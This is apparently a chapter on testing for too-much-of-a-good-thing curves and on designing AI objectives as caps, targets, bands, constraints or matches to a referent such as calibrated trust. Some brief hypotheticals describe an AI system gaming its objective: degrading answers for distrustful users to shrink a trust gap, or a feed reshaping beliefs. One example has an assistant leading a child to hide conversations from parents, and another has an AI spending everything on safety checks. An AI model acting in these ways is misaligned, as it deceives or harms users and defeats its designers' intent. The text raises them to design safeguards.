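Only some inverted Us pass the two-lines test. A psychology paper had claimed that sports teams can have too much talent, based on significant quadratics for basketball and soccer. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, contacted the paper's researchers, who proposed running two lines on their data. The fall in performance at high levels of talent held up in basketball (p = .026) but not in soccer (p = .53). This analysis used the early version of the test, with the badly chosen split, so the soccer result is weak evidence that there was no fall.

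### AI use and creativity

A 2025 paper in a leading psychology journal proposed that people are most creative with a moderate amount of help from AI. It reported two experiments and a survey. In the survey, creative workers rated how much they used AI at work, on scales from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity a week later. A quadratic regression on 188 worker-supervisor pairs had a significant squared term, and the paper concluded that creativity should decline beyond a certain amount of AI use.

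*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalysed the survey. For AI use, 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2, while fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among workers who used it very little, and the quadratic curve followed that rise closely because so many workers were in that range. The two-lines test found no significant inverted U (p = .81).

He then dropped the workers who scored below 2. All the heavy AI users remained in the data, but the quadratic curve no longer fell among them. He also kept the real scores for AI use and replaced the creativity ratings with invented ones that always rose with AI use. When he made the rise between 1 and 2 steep enough, the quadratic regression still produced an inverted U.

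The original result was fragile even by the usual standard. The squared term was not significant without the control variables (p = .14), and the researcher had not specified the controls in his advance plan. He replied to Simonsohn that quadratic regression is the mainstream test in his field. He is right, and that is a reason to be careful with much of the literature on excess.

The survey cannot show an inverted U because it includes at most 18 workers at the high end of AI use. That is a safer conclusion than Simonsohn's, which is that the inverted U is spurious. If creativity ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average for 18 people has a margin of error of about 0.46, compared with 0.23 for the 71 or so at the low end. Heavy AI use could lower creativity by a third of a standard deviation and this survey would probably miss it. A company that maximised AI use because p = .81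 would be making the opposite mistake to the paper's, by assuming that heavy use does no harm.

### Other tests and guidelines

A researcher can also fit a curve that is free to level off or to fall. *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) does this with a hinge, two straight lines that join in a smooth bend:

$$y = a + b_0(x - x_0) + (b_1 - b_0)\,\delta \log\left(1 + e^{(x - x_0)/\delta}\right)$$

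The slope is $b_0$ well to the left of the bend at $x_0$ and $b_1$ well to the right. The parameter $\delta$ sets how gradual the bend is. If $b_1$ is zero, the outcome levels off, and if it is negative, the outcome falls. Because the bend's location is estimated from the data, a hinge largely avoids the false fall that comes from joining two lines at the wrong place. In the five-level example, the hinge could bend sharply at level 2 and stay flat from there.

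The reanalysis concerns a well-known 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues, which used data from 17 industries between 1973 and 1994 to claim that innovation is highest at moderate levels of competition. The hinge model produced 4,000 curves compatible with the data, and all of them declined at high levels of competition. Nelson and Simonsohn had also found a clear decline in these data using a two-line test. So the inverted U is real in a statistical sense, even though the 2005 paper relied on a quadratic to find it. But the paper measured innovation by patents and competition by profit margins, and the reanalysis expresses doubt that the curve tells us much about either, a problem that a better test of shape can't fix.

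Ganz (2022), in *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, proposes a test that fits three models to the same data: a curve that cannot turn, a curve that turns exactly once, and a curve that can turn several times. If one turn fits much better than none, and further turns add little, the data support a U-shape. In more than 200,000 simulated datasets, generated from 405 curves that either kept rising or formed an inverted U, the test produced fewer false positives than the two-lines test and detected more real inverted Us. Combining the two tests worked better still. Like Simonsohn, Ganz both invented the method and chose the curves used to evaluate it, so the safest course is to run both tests and be suspicious if they disagree.

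Haans and colleagues based their guidelines on a review of a strategy journal, where 11% of articles from 2008 to 2012 tested for a U-shape or an inverted U. They ask for a significant squared term, a steep enough slope at both ends of the data, and a turning point well within the data's range. They also suggest splitting the data at the turning point and checking the slope on each side. The split matters most because the first three requirements assume a quadratic curve.

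Their guidelines are more useful for testing how a curve changes from one setting to another, which the newer tests leave aside. A third variable can move the peak, or it can flatten the curve without moving the peak. Researchers often confuse the two. By Kaftan and Bormann's coefficients, the best level of polarization hardly differs between a country with two and a half parties (0.23) and one with three and a half (0.21). But the curve is only about half as steep in the country with more parties, so missing the peak by a given distance does about half as much harm on their model's scale. A designer could use the same target in both countries and worry less about precision in the one with more parties. If the peak had moved much, each country would have needed its own target.

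Haans and colleagues say researchers also overlook the possibility that a curve flips from an inverted U to a U. Kaftan and Bormann's formula flips this way in countries with more than about four and a half parties, where the curve is lowest at moderate polarization. They find that polarization makes hardly any difference with six parties, so the flip is probably an artefact of the formula. If someone put the formula into an automated system without plotting it first, the system would steer these countries towards very low or very high polarization.

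### What existing data cannot settle

Better tests help little when almost nobody falls in the range being tested. The two-lines program never splits the data in the top tenth, so a fall confined to the very top has little influence on the upper line. The drop in European incomes at the highest level of trust is mostly this kind of fall, and Butler and colleagues revealed it by estimating income separately for each level of trust. As Kostyshak explains, that approach needs a very large sample to distinguish neighbouring groups near a peak, because they hardly differ.

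Even if a curve is real, something other than the construct may cause it. Many economists have found that life satisfaction dips in middle age and then recovers. Kostyshak examined this pattern in 98 countries with a test based on how much smoothing a flexible curve needs before it has only one valley. He found that satisfaction with one's finances follows the same pattern and explains much of the dip in life satisfaction. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. Workers who are short of ideas may turn to AI the most, in which case their low creativity would be a cause of their heavy AI use, not a result of it. No test of a curve's shape can rule this out.

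A curve that describes the average may not describe everyone. Economists have argued over a claim that happiness follows a U-shape with age in 145 countries. Bartram objected that he could find the U in pooled data but not in every country. *Happiness and age* (2023) replies that few findings in social science would survive such a demand. That is fair for a general claim about ageing, but a designer needs stronger evidence than a pooled result because a system acts on particular people. Suppose that above level 3 of some construct, eight people in ten gain 1 point per level and the other two lose 2 points. The average rises by 0.4 points per level, so any test on the pooled data will show that more is better, even though the system harms a fifth of its users.

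Many scales have no answer that means "too much". Most questionnaires ask people how far they agree with a statement, and assume that people with more of a trait will agree more strongly. Gorman's *The ambivert advantage* gives the example "I like to follow the rules". An extremely conscientious person may not fully agree, because she follows the rules whether she likes it or not. Her score then puts her among moderately conscientious people, and any harm from her excess is averaged in with their results.

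The alternative is an ideal-point scale, which assumes that people agree most with statements close to their own position and less with statements further away in either direction. For trust in an AI assistant, a moderate statement might be "I rely on its answers after a quick check". Both someone who distrusts the assistant and someone who never checks its answers would reject this. Further statements, such as "I act on its medical advice without looking elsewhere", would tell the two apart. Gorman reports that Carter and colleagues (2014), in two large samples of employees, found curved relations between conscientiousness and job performance every time with ideal-point scoring, but only 37.5% of the time with conventional scoring. Conventional questionnaires may therefore have hidden some turning points, although the additional curves found with ideal-point scoring may not all be real.

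Gorman's own study is weaker evidence because it used a quadratic regression to find an inverted U between the extraversion of 86 customer service employees and their supervisors' ratings. Designers who write new statements for a scale should also describe behaviour without judging it, because a statement like "I trust the assistant too much" partly builds in a link between high scores and bad outcomes.

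Finally, an optimiser can take people to levels that nobody in the data had reached, where any fitted curve is a guess. Even within the observed range, people who reached a high level by themselves may differ from people whom a system pushed there. Complete trust in strangers after a lifetime among honest neighbours is different from trust that a feed has raised in a month.

### Experiments that set the dose

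Assigning the dose at random solves most of these problems. Researchers choose several levels, including some above those now common, and assign enough people to each. This rules out reverse causation and puts as many people at the top of the range as in the middle. Kirk and colleagues did this with five levels of warmth in a chatbot. Two levels can show only whether one is better than the other, and three can show that the effect reverses but only roughly where.

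Researchers usually control the system's behaviour rather than the construct itself, so they have to check that changing the behaviour also changes the construct. In the photo experiment by Li and colleagues, changing an AI's displayed confidence altered how often people took its advice but left their reported trust about the same. A curve from that experiment describes the effects of displayed confidence, so a designer couldn't use it to set a level of trust.

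Researchers should also choose which two levels to compare before seeing the data, or use one half of the sample to find the peak and the other half to test whether the top level does worse. Picking the level with the best average and comparing the top level with it in the same data can make chance look like a fall. Even if all five levels were equally good, one of the lower four would have the best average four times in five.

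Such experiments are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two levels, researchers need about 390 people at each level, or nearly 2,000 for five levels. To detect a difference of 0.1, they need almost 8,000 for five levels. They can save money by assigning more people to the upper levels, where more might stop being better, and fewer to the lower ones. Longer trials add even more expense, but a short trial may end before a harm such as dependence appears.

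Experiments also raise an ethical problem, because they can locate a turning point only by taking some people past it. Researchers can raise the dose in small steps, stop at the first sign of harm, and exclude especially vulnerable people. But excluding them leaves the effects on them untested, and the finished system will probably reach them. Some constructs cannot be tested by experiment at all, since researchers cannot, for example, randomly assign countries to have different ideological distances between their parties.

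Researchers can avoid part of the problem by starting with people who already have a high dose and randomly lowering it for some of them, so that nobody is exposed to more than they had chosen. If the people whose dose was lowered do better than the rest, the high dose was probably past the turning point. A null result is harder to interpret, because some harms may persist after the dose falls. Cutting an attached user's time with a chatbot could also make her feel worse for a few weeks even if it helps her in the end.

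### A procedure for choosing a construct

A designer who is thinking of building a construct into an objective could work in this order:

1. **Name the outcome and the possible harm.** Write down what the construct is supposed to improve, for whom, and how too much of it could make things worse. If trust could do harm by reducing checking, for example, measure checking too.
2. **Inspect the scale.** See whether its highest answers describe an excess or only a healthy amount, and whether it mixes two kinds of thing that need separate scores. Repair it before collecting more data.
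3. **Count the people at the top.** Plot how many people are at each level, and mark the highest level that the system could produce. If that mark lies beyond the data, existing evidence can't clear the construct at that level, whatever the tests find.
4. **Decide how large a fall would matter.** Do this before looking at the outcome, so that the answer doesn't bend to fit the result.
5. **Test the shape.** Plot a smooth curve, then run the two-lines test and preferably the Goldilocks test as well. Report the slope of the upper line with its confidence interval, and don't rely on a squared term.
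6. **Repeat the test in groups that might differ,** such as new and long-standing users, or lonely and sociable ones. Choose the groups in advance, since a search through dozens will turn up a false peak somewhere.
7. **Run a dose experiment** if the system could move people far, or if steps 3 to 6 leave the answer open. Begin with small steps, or with reductions among people whose dose is already high.

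The result of step 5 can show a fall, rule out a fall large enough to matter, or be inconclusive, and people often mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of safety. Suppose the designer decided in step 4 that a loss of 0.1 points per level would matter. If the confidence interval for the upper slope runs from −0.02 to 0.04, the data rule out a loss of that size, and she can treat the construct as safe within the range they cover. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.3, the slope is also not significant, but she has learned very little, because two more levels of the construct might bring a gain of 0.6 points or a loss of 1.

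If the result is inconclusive, she should let the system raise the construct only as far as the evidence still shows a benefit. If the curve has already begun to flatten there, she loses little by stopping, even if the outcome would have kept rising slowly. She can then raise the limit one step at a time for a randomly chosen group of users, and go further only if they do at least as well as everyone else. This works only if she keeps measuring the outcome itself. If she can't, she should leave the construct out of the objective, because she couldn't tell when the system had gone too far.

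## Goals defined as a match between two quantities

A turning point that researchers find today may be wrong next year. If people do best at a trust level of 6 because most sellers in their town are honest, the best level drops when the honest sellers leave. For a construct like this, a designer can define the objective as a match. She picks a construct $x$ and a referent $r$, and the system minimises the gap between them. Three common ways to measure the gap are

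$$|x - r| \qquad\qquad (x - r)^2 \qquad\qquad D(p, q)$$

The last is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they move apart.

While sellers' honesty stays at 6, a system that aims for a fixed trust level of 6 produces the same result as one that matches trust to honesty. If honesty falls to 3, the fixed-target system keeps people's trust at 6, while the matching system lowers it to 3. Matching requires measuring trust and honesty on the same scale, however, and a trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%.

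The formula for the gap matters too. If two people are wrong by 1 and 5 points, their absolute gaps add up to 6, the same as if both were wrong by 3. Their squared gaps add up to 26 in the first case and 18 in the second, so a system that minimises squared gaps gives the most weight to the largest errors.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust already has this form. But *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers still have no single definition of appropriate trust.

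Many studies have ignored the referent altogether. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, complains that researchers usually count a rise in trust as a success without knowing whether people should trust the model. A good explanation of a bad model ought to lower trust. Miller sorts the possibilities as follows:

| | Trustworthy system | Untrustworthy system |
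|---|---|---|
| Person trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| Person distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

A designer also has to decide what the system should be trustworthy for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people trust an AI to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time overall but usually right about one group of applicants. A loan officer who trusts it only for that group trusts it too much if $r$ is its overall accuracy, but about the right amount if $r$ is its accuracy for that group.

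Trust may also need two scores. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, gave the most widely used trust questionnaire to 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted two qualities, trust and distrust, better than a single scale. Researchers often reverse the five distrust items and average them with the seven trust items. Someone who answers 6 out of 7 on every item then averages 4.3, almost the same as an indifferent person who answers 4 on every item. The split may partly reflect the wording, since people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones. But a designer who matched only the average would treat a user with high trust and high distrust as if she were indifferent.

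### What people believe about their opponents

A feed could also try to correct people's beliefs about their political opponents. Here $x$ is what someone thinks the other side believes, and $r$ is what it really believes. Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019), in *The Perception Gap*, studied this difference in the United States for More in Common, an organisation that works against polarization. Yudkin reported for CNN (2019) that Republicans thought 52% of Democrats agreed that "most police are bad people", when only 15% did. Democrats thought 49% of Republicans denied that racism exists, when the true figure was 21%.

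The goal of making beliefs more accurate partly answers Rostbøll's objection that people sometimes have good reason to be angry with the other side. Hiding real corruption would not serve that goal, and people who learn of the corruption can stay angry.

Accurate beliefs may not make people much friendlier, though. Kleinfeld's (2023) research review, *Polarization, Democracy, and Political Violence in the United States*, concludes that correcting misperceptions can reduce dislike of the other party. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) found the effects of such corrections less robust and consistent than researchers had hoped. Designers can still use the objective if they value accuracy for its own sake, but they also have to measure hostility if they want to reduce it.

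The group being judged also needs a precise definition. Kleinfeld reports that the most politically active Americans misjudge the other side's voters most, and suggests that one reason is that they correctly see how far apart the politicians are. Someone who thinks of senators when a survey asks about "Republicans" may give an answer that is accurate for senators but wrong for Republican voters.

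Averages can also hide errors. Researchers asked more than 9,400 people about abortion, gun control or immigration, and had them guess how 20 Democrats or 20 Republicans would answer on a scale from 0 to 10. According to the Annenberg School's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity*, the study's lead author thinks the greater problem may be that people don't see how much views vary within each party.

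Suppose ten opponents hold positions 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and a voter thinks all ten are at 5. Her average is right, but she is wrong about eight of them. A divergence called the earth mover's distance measures this error as the average distance her guesses would have to move to match the true distribution. Here that distance is 1.2 points.

### Recommendations that match a viewer's interests

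Steck (2018) argues in *Calibrated Recommendations* that if a viewer has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 70% of the films a service recommends to her should be romances and 30% action films.

Suppose 70% of the films a viewer has watched are romances and 30% are action films. A system that knows only these shares and maximises accuracy would recommend no action films. Always guessing romance predicts the genre of her next film correctly 70% of the time, whereas guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time is correct in only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of cases.

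Knowing more about individual films may not help. Steck estimates from ratings in MovieLens, a public data set, that viewers are about 2.1 times as likely to choose the top film in a genre as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film. Even the tenth romance is therefore more likely to be chosen than the top action film, so romances fill all ten places.

Steck measures the gap between her history and her recommendations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

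$$C = \sum_g p(g) \log \frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)} \qquad \tilde q(g) = 0.99\,q(g) + 0.01\,p(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the share of genre $g$ in her history and $q(g)$ is its share in her recommendations. The small adjustment to $q$ keeps the formula finite when a genre is missing. For a list of ten films, it gives these results:

| Romances and action films | Correct genre guesses | Gap $C$ |
|---|---|---|
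| 10 and 0 | 70% | 1.134 |
| 9 and 1 | 66% | 0.149 |
| 8 and 2 | 62% | 0.028 |
| 7 and 3 | 58% | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 54% | 0.021 |

The gap is measured over the whole list, so an eighth romance makes the list worse. A feed that scores each post separately and sums the points can't penalize excess this way, because the twentieth caring post adds as many points as the first.

Steck's system weighs the match against the total predicted relevance of the films, $s$, by maximising

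$$(1 - \lambda)\,s - \lambda\,C$$

The weight $\lambda$ has to be large. Suppose each romance has a relevance of 0.7 and each action film 0.3. The first action film enters the list once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.29, the second at 0.77 and the third at 0.94. A designer who set $\lambda$ at 0.5, expecting an even compromise, would get nine romances and one action film.

Steck mostly used 0.99. With lists of 50 films, this cut the average gap from 0.185 to 0.009, but it also lowered recall from 0.464 to 0.417. Recall measures how many of the films he had held back for testing appeared in the lists. It fell more with lists of ten films, from 0.209 to 0.090.

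Real viewers may lose less than these figures suggest, because a test on old data counts a film as a miss if the viewer never saw it, even if they would have enjoyed it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) surveyed 53 papers in *Calibrated Recommendations* and found only one test on a working service. It matched the popularity of recommended items to each user's habits, and users clicked about as often as before. That is encouraging, but one test of matching popularity is weak evidence about matching genres.

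### When errors cost different amounts

Someone who trusts an AI's advice about a medicine too much could end up in hospital, while someone who trusts it too little may only have to phone a pharmacist. If the AI's designer knows exactly how reliable the advice is, she should still aim for trust that matches its reliability, because that avoids both errors. If she is unsure, she should aim for less trust than her best estimate of its reliability would justify.

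Suppose each unit of excess costs $a$ and each unit of shortfall costs $b$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the referent is below $x$. Raising $x$ slightly costs $a$ per unit if the referent is already below it, and saves $b$ per unit if the referent is above it. The designer should stop where the expected cost equals the expected saving:

$$a\,F(x) = b\,(1 - F(x)) \quad\text{so}\quad F(x) = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

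If excess is three times as harmful as an equal shortfall, the best level $x$ satisfies $F(x) = 1/4$, which puts it at the 25th percentile of the referent's estimated distribution. Shops use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order when they can't return unsold copies.

For example, suppose a designer thinks that an AI's accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 90%. If each point below the true accuracy does 1 unit of harm and each point above it does 3, aiming for 60%, the 25th percentile, does 15 units of harm on average. Aiming for 50% or 70% does 20, and aiming for 90% does 60. Better measurement lets her aim closer to the midpoint. If she learns that the accuracy is between 68% and 72%, she should aim for 69%, which is 1 point below the midpoint instead of 10.

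The percentile rule assumes that harm rises in proportion to the error. If harm rises with the square of the error instead, and excess still counts three times as much as shortfall, the best level in the first example is about 65%.

The ratio also depends on whose losses the designer counts. Patients suffer when they trust bad advice, but a company may lose more money when patients ignore good advice. If the company treats a shortfall in trust as three times as bad as an excess, the same formula gives the 75th percentile, so the company will aim for 80%.

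A designer can also penalize errors unequally without noticing. Steck's formula gives a gap about 30% larger for one romance too many than for one too few (0.0275 against 0.0212). Steck wanted this difference because it protects a viewer's minor interests, but someone who borrowed the formula for another purpose might not want it.

### Closing the gap by changing the referent

If people trust a system as though it were right 60% of the time, and it is right 80% of the time, the gap can be closed by earning more trust or by making the system less accurate. No company would make its system less accurate on purpose, but an automated system might do so. Suppose a service can answer each question with an expensive model or a cheaper, less accurate one, and its objective includes reducing the trust gap. It could reduce the gap by giving the cheaper model to users who don't trust the service.

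The same can happen with political beliefs. The gap between 15% and 52% would disappear if more Democrats came to think that most police are bad people. According to Kleinfeld, voters who hear more polarizing rhetoric from their own leaders may change their views to fit what they think their party believes. A feed full of each party's most extreme politicians would mislead people at first, but might later make their false beliefs true.

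The obvious safeguard is to let the system change only $x$ and leave changes in $r$ to people. Where that is impossible, the objective needs a separate reward for $r$, such as accuracy, large enough that lowering $r$ never increases the total reward.

### A match by accident

A company with a large budget may build an accurate model and give it an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of its interface, their trust may match its accuracy, but it won't fall if the next version is less accurate. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so trust in a trustworthy system can still be unwarranted.

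Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by handicapping it.
3. Measure their trust again.

If accuracy drops from 80% to 60% and trust drops from 80 to 62 on the same scale, most of the trust was warranted. If trust drops only to 78, it depended mostly on something other than accuracy. Miller adds that people must have something to lose, since they don't need to trust a system whose mistakes can't harm them. In one design he recommends, participants get to know a better and a worse AI, then choose one for each task without seeing its answer. An explanation that helps them pick the better AI improves the match between trust and performance by helping them judge performance.

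A short test can miss some warranted trust. Someone may trust a medical system because it has passed years of careful trials, which Jacovi and colleagues count as a good reason. If researchers secretly make the system perform worse for an hour, that person may not notice and may keep trusting it. The researchers would have to publish the poorer results or wait until the person learns of them.

The same idea applies to beliefs about opponents. A voter who assumes everyone is moderate will be right about a moderate party, but may still believe the party is moderate after extremists take it over.

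### Referents that the system shapes

A film service usually infers a viewer's interests from what she has watched, which depends partly on what the service recommended. Suppose Steck's viewer spends a year using a system that maximises accuracy and watches another 100 films, all romances. Her history is now 170 romances and 30 action films. If the service then adopts a matching objective, it will recommend 85% romances and 15% action films. This will count as a perfect match with her taste, even though the service's earlier recommendations partly created that taste.

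Old preferences can go out of date, as Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out, so some services give recent films more weight. That would make matters worse in this case, because if only the last 100 films counted, her target would be 100% romances.

Steck suggests mixing her history with a broader distribution $p_0$ that includes genres she has never watched:

$$\bar p(g) = \beta\,p_0(g) + (1 - \beta)\,p(g)$$

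With ten genres, equal shares in $p_0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, her original target becomes 64% romances, 28% action films and 1% for each of the other eight genres. This gives her a chance to show new interests, but a list of ten films has little room for genres with a target of 1%. The service could also learn from films she searches for herself, which its recommendations influence less, or ask her what she wants. Asking matters most when habits and wishes differ, as they do for someone who watches gambling videos every night but is trying to stop.

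### Referents that nobody can know

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that matching trust to trustworthiness makes sense only for some decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly indicates that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was accurate if judged by the length of the path, but she learns little from that about whether she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

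Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the possible situations and their consequences, and can at least in principle learn the probabilities. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknowable. They argue that calibration fails in large-world problems in three ways. First, nobody can say whether the advice was correct. Second, the AI may change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice. Third, calibration takes the aims and options as given, when working these out may be the hardest part of the decision.

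They therefore separate three questions the hiker can ask: which path to take, how to decide, and what her goals and options are. Following the tool is one way to decide, alongside others such as applying a rule or taking small steps. Trust calibration helps her judge whether to hand the choice to the tool, but not whether speed should matter more than shelter.

Benk and Sokol consider two replies. The first is that people judge decisions by their results, and most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. Benk and Sokol accept that this makes it hard to judge decisions by the reasoning behind them. The second is that calibration only needs better mathematics, such as the benchmark by Guo and colleagues. They answer that the benchmark assumes known payoffs and an ideal user, so it works only once the problem is defined. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who found that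 studies of AI advice often leave the decision problem underspecified and concluded that studies without such a framework can't support rigorous claims about how people should decide. Benk and Sokol agree with the finding but object that the conclusion would rule out the decisions that matter most.

They are right that some decisions have no usable referent. The percentile rule can't help there either, because it needs a probability distribution. But their example is a weak illustration of this, because park rangers could count injuries on each path during storms, and a tool with those figures could have warned the hiker. The hiker's tool considered only distance, a fault its designers could fix.

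Many open-ended decisions include some questions that have answers. When a woman asks a chatbot about leaving her husband, no one can measure whether she should leave, but a lawyer can check whether what it tells her about custody law is true. A designer can set the objective of matching her trust to the chatbot's accuracy on the law, and leave out the rest of the decision. Benk and Sokol would like people and AI systems to work out the remaining uncertainties together, but they offer no measure of how well a system does this. A designer can still require the chatbot to ask about the woman's aims before advising her, without scoring it on this.

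## Choosing between a cap, a target, a band and a constraint

Nobody knows of a quantity that a chatbot's warmth should match. For constructs like warmth, a designer has to choose a level and write it into the objective as a cap, a target, a band or a constraint. A cap often fails to prevent excess, and the other three can lead a system to different choices.

### What each form rewards

In these formulas, $x$ is the level of the construct and $R$ is something else the designer wants, such as usefulness.

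| Form | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | $\min(x, c)$ | More of the construct up to $c$, and nothing for going further |
| Target | $-(x - t)^2$ | Closeness to $t$ from either side |
| Band | $-\max(l - x,\ 0,\ x - u)^2$ | Being anywhere from $l$ to $u$, with a growing penalty outside |
| Constraint | maximise $R$ subject to $l \le x \le u$ | As much $R$ as possible while the construct stays from $l$ to $u$ |

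With a cap of 7, levels 7 and 10 both earn 7 points. The system neither gains nor loses by going past 7, so the level can keep rising if something else in the objective raises it. With a target of 5, a level of 6 loses 1 point and a level of 8 loses 9. With a band from 4 to 7, a level of 8 loses 1 point, while levels of 4.1 and 6.9 both lose nothing. A constraint rules out every option outside the limits and gives the construct no score, so the system picks the remaining option with the most $R$.

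Giving a system a target changes what it maximises, but it still maximises just as strongly. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* proves that keeping an internal state near a setpoint is equivalent to maximising reward, if the reward is the reduction in distance from the setpoint. For example, with a target of 5 and squared distances, moving from 3 to 5 gives a reward of 4, and moving on from 5 to 7 gives a reward of −4.

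### Three older methods

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the social scientist Herbert Simon, questioned the assumption that people choose the best possible option. They rarely know enough to do so, and often settle for one that is good enough, which researchers now call satisficing. Simon gave the example of a man selling his house who considers anything over $15,000 satisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time, he can take the first that meets his price. He would happily accept $25,000, but he stops at a lower price because he can't see future offers. Satisficing therefore gives people a reason to stop looking for more, but not to avoid it.

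Goal programming comes closer to a target or a band. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, date its origin to about 1952. A planner sets a goal for each quantity, either a single value or a range, and a penalty for missing it. The penalty can be steeper on one side than on the other. For example, when the US Coast Guard had to decide what percentage of oil transfers between ships and shore to monitor, its penalty curve was flat from 20% to 40% and rose outside that range.

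A third method, from manufacturing, is the "desirability function", which Derringer and Suich proposed in 1980. It turns each quality of a product into a score from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (ideal). *Multiple responses*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains their example of a rubber compound for tyres. The score for resistance to wear rises until resistance reaches a level that counts as high enough, which is a cap. Hardness has a target of 67.5 and scores 0 below 60 or above 75.

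The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, which is the fourth root of their product. The best recipe scored 0.34, 1, 0.49 and 0.76, for an overall score of about 0.60. If its hardness had been 76, the overall score would have been 0, however well the rubber resisted wear. Desirability functions thus allow trade-offs only inside the limits. Engineers still use them, and *Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning With Desirability Functions* (2025) applies them to the settings of machine learning models.

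Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems in general several targets and penalising the squared distance from each. He compares this to the way a body regulates its temperature or hunger.

### Four versions of an assistant

Suppose a company has built four versions of an AI assistant and has to release one. It has scored each version's usefulness from 0 to 100 and measured how heavily users rely on it from 0 to 10. It believes that users do best when reliance is about 5, and that serious harm begins above 7.

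| Version | Usefulness | Reliance | Cap at 7 | Target of 5 | Band from 4 to 7 | Usefulness within 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 | 3 | −4 | −1 | ruled out |
| B | 60 | 6 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 9 | 7 | −16 | −4 | ruled out |
| D | 65 | 6.9 | 6.9 | −3.61 | 0 | 65 |

Maximising reliance selects C. The cap also selects C, because C earns 7 points and D only 6.9, even though C is far into the harmful range. The target selects B. The band leaves B and D tied, and the constraint breaks the tie in favour of D because D is more useful.

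The company could also subtract $k$ times the band penalty from usefulness. C would then score $70 - 4k$ and D would score 65, so C wins if $k$ is below 1.25 and D wins if it is above. The weight $k$ sets how much extra usefulness can make up for excess, so a low $k$ can favor a more useful option even if it falls outside the band.

D's reliance is 0.1 below the limit of 7. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.3, there is roughly a 37% chance that D's true reliance is above the limit. A constraint will often lead to a choice this close to the limit. Among these versions, usefulness always rises with reliance, so a system that maximises usefulness will go as close to the upper limit as it can.

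The company can allow for this by setting the limit in the objective below the one it cares about. To be about 95% sure that true reliance is below 7, it would have to reject any version that measures above 6.5. That would rule out D and leave B, which is 5 points less useful. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) instead gives an AI agent a range to reach and nothing to maximise, which should remove the pressure towards the edge. In this example, though, it would also remove the reason to prefer a more useful version.

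### Which form to use

The shape of the outcome curve narrows the choice. If the outcome levels off and never falls, a cap is enough, because going further only wastes effort. If the outcome has a peak, a target fits better, since the loss near a smooth peak grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. In the first section's invented example, the outcome of trust was $c(12 - c)$, which equals $36 - (c - 6)^2$, so a squared penalty around a target of 6 matches the loss exactly. If the top of the curve is nearly flat, a band leaves room to choose a level based on other goals. European incomes, for instance, hardly differed between trust levels of 7 and 9, so if trust caused those incomes, a system designed only to raise income would have no reason to favour either level.

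Uncertainty about where the peak is gives designers a weaker reason to use a band than it may seem. Suppose the best level is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Aiming for 6 loses 4 points either way. A band from 4 to 8 would allow the system to settle at 8, which loses either 16 points or none, an average of 8. The target is better here even though it is certain to miss the best level. A band makes more sense if the designer can't give even rough odds for the levels within it, or if the differences between them are too small to matter.

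She also has to decide whether benefits can outweigh the excess. If an assistant makes people slightly too reliant but saves them hours of work, they may reasonably accept that trade, so a penalty is appropriate. If it gets a child to hide conversations from her parents, no amount of usefulness makes up for that wrong, and the designer needs a constraint. Suppose the company builds a fifth version with a usefulness of 90 and a reliance of 9. Even with a penalty weight of $k = 5$, it would score 70 and beat D, but the constraint would still reject it.

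Charnes and Cooper let goals have either weights, which permit trade-offs, or "preemptive" priorities, which rank one goal so far above another that no gain in the lower goal can make up for a loss in the higher one. Pihlakas warns that strict priorities can cause extreme losses in lower-ranked goals. For example, an AI that put safety checks above everything else might spend all its resources on checking. He often prefers penalties that grow with the square of the violation, so that small violations can still be traded off against other goals, but large ones are almost impossible to justify.

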